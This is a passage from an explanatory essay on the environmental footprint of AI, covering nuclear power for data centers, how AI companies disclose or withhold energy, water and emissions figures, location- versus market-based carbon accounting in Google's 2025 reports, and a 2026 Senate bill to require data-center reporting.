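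Krietzberg also reported Han and colleagues' recommendation that technology companies compensate the communities they harm. He returned to the question of who should pay in September 2025, when he interviewed Senator Mark Kelly for Puck. As Krietzberg described it, Kelly's plan would charge AI companies for a federal fund because they strain infrastructure and threaten workers' jobs. The fund would pay for infrastructure and worker retraining, not compensation for pollution.

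### Reactors and the speed of licensing

Nuclear power would avoid most of this pollution, because reactors burn no fossil fuel, although they still need a lot of cooling water. According to Puck's summary of Krietzberg's article *A.I. Goes Nuclear!*, published on 14 November 2025, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are "betting big" on nuclear energy for their data centers, and nuclear safety experts warn of risks from weakened regulation. In his post about the article, Krietzberg wrote that the push came from an industry short of energy, and that the White House was deregulating in language that often mirrored the companies' own.

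One argument for faster licensing is that data centers need power sooner than the usual process can deliver new reactors. Another, which President Trump made in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, is that delay itself does harm. The order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

Some opponents of this haste support nuclear power, including Sofia Guerra, a safety specialist quoted in AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, and Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's head AI scientist. Both think that fast-tracked licenses and the AI-driven rush to build are dangerous. Guerra argues that nuclear power is safe "because we make it safe", through long licensing reviews and careful study of whatever goes wrong. She doesn't estimate how much a shorter review would raise the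 risk of an accident. But if she is right, the industry's good safety record is weak evidence for relaxing the rules, since regulators and operators achieved it under the slow process.

Khlaaf and Guerra also worry about using LLMs in the nuclear industry itself. On 3 December 2025, less than three weeks after Krietzberg's article, a US Department of Energy scientist told a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency that nuclear energy and AI could support each other in a "virtuous cycle". Under the plan, according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*, AI could replace humans in power plants. In AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*, Khlaaf calls the proposals "quite concerning" and objects to "the elimination of human intervention". She took the presentation as confirmation that using generative AI in nuclear licensing was now the department's strategy, whereas earlier examples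 could have been seen as isolated experiments by private companies.

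## What AI companies disclose and what they withhold

In June 2023 Krietzberg blamed the "near impossibility" of estimating popular LLMs' carbon footprints on "a critical lack of transparency". Luccioni told him that most large models were closed, so researchers didn't know where they ran or how big they were, and could hardly do meaningful studies of them. Krietzberg added that the amount of cooling water was "also unknown", and quoted the water researchers' remark that "such information has been kept as a secret". OpenAI did not respond to Krietzberg.

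He didn't say which figures companies ought to publish, and no company explains its secrecy in the article. Luccioni's answer also conflates opening a model with disclosing its energy use. A company can keep a model closed and still publish the electricity it uses, as Google later did for the median Gemini prompt. Outsiders can measure an open model's electricity use on their own machines, as Luccioni and her co-authors did with Bloom, but they can't tell from that how efficiently the developer runs it for millions of customers.

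### Figures for models and prompts

The French company Mistral has disclosed more than most AI companies. In July 2025 it published a life-cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2, conducted with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency, ADEME. Training the model and running it for 18 months caused emissions of 20,400 tonnes of CO2e and consumed 281 million liters of water. Generating a 400-token answer, about a page of text, caused emissions of 1.14 grams of CO2e and consumed 45 ml of water.

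Mistral's reported emissions per answer are about 13 times Google's location-based figure for Gemini, and its reported water use is about 170 times Google's. Much of the gap in water probably comes from how the companies counted it. Google counted only the water its data centers consume, while a life-cycle assessment like Mistral's also includes water used elsewhere, for example in generating electricity. Mistral didn't publish the electricity use behind its figures, so nobody can recalculate them using Google's method.

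Altman published less. His blog post put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh of electricity and 0.000085 gallons of water, about a third of a milliliter. He didn't say which models he had averaged, whether images and long reasoning tasks counted, or whether the electricity included cooling and idle machines. Such choices matter, since a narrower count would have cut Google's result by more than half.

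An average could be more useful than Google's median, because multiplying it by the number of queries gives total energy use. At Altman's average of 0.34 Wh per query, a billion queries a day would use 124 million kWh a year. If he left out the most demanding uses, that total is too low, but his post doesn't include enough information to estimate by how much.

### One data center, two footprints

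Location-based and market-based accounting can give very different results for the same data center. For example, a hypothetical grid might supply 1,000 million kWh a year, with 200 million from wind farms and 800 million from coal and gas plants that emit 625 grams of CO2 per kWh. The plants emit 500,000 tonnes a year, so the grid's average is 500 grams per kWh. If a data center uses 100 million kWh from this grid, the location-based method applies that average and gives 50,000 tonnes.

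Now the data center's owner buys certificates from the wind farms for 100 million kWh. Each certificate entitles the buyer to claim a unit of clean electricity. By the market-based method, the data center's emissions are zero, even though the coal and gas plants burn as much fuel as before.

Those 50,000 tonnes should be counted in the emissions of the grid's other customers. With half the wind power sold, the remaining electricity averages 556 grams per kWh. If the other customers keep using the 500-gram average, all the grid's customers together report 450,000 tonnes while the plants emit 500,000. Google's parent company, Alphabet, concedes the problem in the schedules attached to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*. Outside Europe, it has no third-party averages that exclude clean power claimed by others, and this "may result in double counting between electricity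 consumers".

The market-based method still has some merit. If the owner's contract pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built, emissions fall somewhere, and the location-based figure barely reflects the reduction. But the company can report the same market-based zero whether the wind farm is new or decades old.

The methods can give very different results. According to Meta's published notes on its Llama 3.1 models, training them caused 11,390 tonnes of emissions by the location-based method and none by the market-based one. In September 2024 the Guardian made a similar comparison for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, and calculated that emissions from data centers they owned between 2020 and 2022 were probably 7.62 times what the companies officially reported.

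### Google's 2025 accounts

Alphabet reports both figures. These are its 2025 emissions from purchased energy, in millions of tonnes of CO2e:

| Region | Location-based | Market-based | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 11.67 | 0.78 | 93% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1.10 | 0.13 | 88% |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.01 | 89% |
| Asia-Pacific | 2.25 | 1.88 | 16% |
| World | 15.15 | 2.82 | 81% |

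Asia-Pacific accounts for 15 percent of Google's electricity emissions by one method and two thirds by the other, which credits clean power purchases, because Google has bought so little clean power there. According to S&P Global (2026), scarce land in Singapore, Taiwan and Japan leaves little room for wind and solar farms, and Google's score for carbon-free energy in the region is 13 percent. Google can still report matching 100 percent of its electricity with renewable purchases because that figure compares a year's purchases with a year's consumption worldwide.

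In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Google's chief sustainability officer, Kate Brandt (2026), says that operational emissions fell 2 percent in 2025 although electricity demand rose 37 percent. She takes this as proof that the company can separate its growth from its carbon footprint. Her figure is market-based. Dividing Alphabet's market-based emissions by the 44 TWh of energy it used gives roughly 64 grams per kWh, down from 94 in 2024. The same calculation with location-based emissions gives roughly 344 grams, compared with 345 in 2024. These results are slightly off because some of the energy was fuel, but they suggest that the grids supplying Google got no cleaner and that its location-based emissions grew about as fast as its demand. Google bought clean power faster than it added data centers, which is a narrower achievement than the one Brandt describes.

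Whether Google's emissions rose or fell last year also depends on which emissions are counted. The headline *Google's Carbon Emissions Fall, But AI Makes Its Net-Zero "Moonshoot" Goal Harder* is correct only for operational emissions. Supply chain emissions, which include making servers and building data centers, rose 25 percent. For its climate goals, Google uses an "ambition-based" total that covers both. Brandt's figures put that total at around 14 million tonnes and imply a rise of nearly a fifth.

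Even this total is smaller than the one in Alphabet's full accounts, which is 18.8 million tonnes with market-based accounting for electricity and about 31 million with location-based accounting. ESG Dive explains that the smaller total leaves out some food and other purchases that Google considers peripheral, and is reduced by certificates that cover part of its suppliers' electricity. Brandt writes that nine products helped others cut an estimated 41 million tonnes, "roughly three times Google's own emissions". That is 2.2 times the market-based figure in the full accounts, or 1.3 times the location-based one. The nine include thermostats, route planning and self-driving cars, but no general-purpose chatbot.

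Campaigners quoted by Computer Weekly in 2025 said that Google's claims were "coming up short" and that its leadership was withholding the transparency people deserve. The criticism is fair to the headline claims but less fair to the accounts, where anyone can find the larger number. Ernst & Young reviewed the figures and found nothing that needed material correction, but this kind of review gives only "limited assurance", much less than a full examination would.

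Readers can't use these disclosures to answer Krietzberg's question about ChatGPT or its rivals. Alphabet breaks its emissions down by region and by gas, not by product, so readers can't separate Gemini's emissions from those of Search or YouTube. Amazon's company-wide total is even less informative about AI because it also covers warehouses and deliveries.

The water figures are also incomplete. Alphabet's 2025 figure of 10.9 billion gallons (41 billion liters) covers only water consumed in its own operations. If generating its electricity consumed water at the US average rate given in *Making AI Less Thirsty*, power plants consumed another 138 billion liters.

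### Competition as a reason for secrecy

Companies mostly say that they withhold figures because of competition. AI laboratories generally treat the amount of computation used in training as a trade secret, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The article reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Claude's developer, Anthropic, acknowledged that publishing such data would have some downside for the company. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". The same argument would apply to a good deal of energy data, though the redacted evidence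 wasn't about the environment.

The argument is reasonable for training. A rival that knew how much electricity a training run used, and which chips it ran on, could estimate how much computation went into the model. It could then judge how much of the model's quality came from spending and how much from better methods.

The argument for confidentiality is much weaker for a data center's yearly water use or total emissions, because these figures cover many models and often many customers. Google published the energy use of a median prompt without revealing Gemini's size or the number of prompts. In its accounts, Alphabet combines emissions from capital goods, such as servers and buildings, with those from customers' use of its products "for business confidentiality purposes", but also says the customers' part isn't material. Readers can conclude that nearly all of the combined 9 million tonnes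 comes from capital goods, so combining the figures hides very little.

Voluntary disclosure also lets companies choose when to publish. Google published its Gemini study after a year in which, by its own account, the energy used per median prompt had fallen sharply. A company whose figures had worsened would have had less reason to publish, so the available numbers may well make the industry look better than it is.

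### Outside guesses can be too high or too low

Figures that companies withhold can be lower than outsiders assume, and this seems to be true of Anthropic's training runs. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic had already told a writer in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025).

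Kaplan's figure helps with one of Luccioni's unknowns, but it has to be converted to energy. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 10²⁶ operations take about 97 million kWh. That is a little over twice the IEA's estimate for GPT-4. It would cause about 5,500 tonnes of emissions on the French grid that powered Bloom's training and about 42,000 tonnes on the grid that powered GPT-3's. Overestimating the computation by a factor of three would triple the carbon estimate, but not knowing the location could introduce an even larger error.

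A commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that "most" in the statement leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. McCandlish acknowledged that the company can't see its rivals' training data, so the correction may not apply to OpenAI or Google. But he had some reason to keep quiet, because Anthropic wants regulators to lower the threshold for overseeing a model to 10²⁵ operations, and he expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

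Outsiders have also guessed too low, as Ludvigsen did when he first assumed that 16 GPUs ran all of ChatGPT. Krietzberg was therefore right that the lack of data made the footprint hard to estimate, but that lack gives no reason to think the footprint is larger than the estimates.

### A bill to make reporting compulsory

U.S. Senator Edward Markey has twice proposed a law on AI's environmental impacts. His earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024*, would have created a voluntary reporting system for companies, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement standards. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct.

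The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) would require anyone operating an AI data center with a capacity or peak load above 50 megawatts to report to the EPA every year. The agency would write the reporting rules, which would have to cover electricity from the grid, on-site generators and backup systems, as well as water, local pollution, electronic waste, noise and "carbon intensity per task". The reports would have to be detailed enough for the EPA to check, and the agency would publish them as far as practicable. If an operator filed nothing within six months of the deadline, the EPA could fine it based on the size of its facilities and the length of the delay.

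The bill would also order a federal study of AI's environmental effects within a year, half the time allowed in 2024. NIST would convene a group to develop ways of measuring those effects, with at least three members from tribal communities that have AI data centers and three from cities or counties that do. In the announcement from Senator Markey's office (2026), Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen says that communities can't judge a proposed data center when developers "lock all the detail behind non-disclosures". The bill would be an improvement for those communities because reports on individual sites would include details that are missing from a company-wide total, such as the use of turbines like those in Memphis.

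The bill would do less for someone trying to estimate ChatGPT's footprint. It requires reports from data center operators, which may not be the companies that developed the models, and it doesn't explicitly require figures for each model or tenant. The 2024 version also invited reports from developers. The bill's usefulness would depend heavily on how the EPA defined a "task". A site containing only the equipment that trained GPT-4, which drew around 22 megawatts, would have fallen below the reporting threshold.

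Companies could also ask the EPA not to publish some of the information they report. The bill exempts trade secrets and confidential business data protected under the Freedom of Information Act. The EPA would still receive those figures, which it can't count on now, but independent researchers would not see them.

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Environment and Public Works on 9 June 2026. Representative Don Beyer had introduced the House companion bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), a day earlier. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. All five Senate sponsors are Democrats, and Republicans hold the Senate majority.
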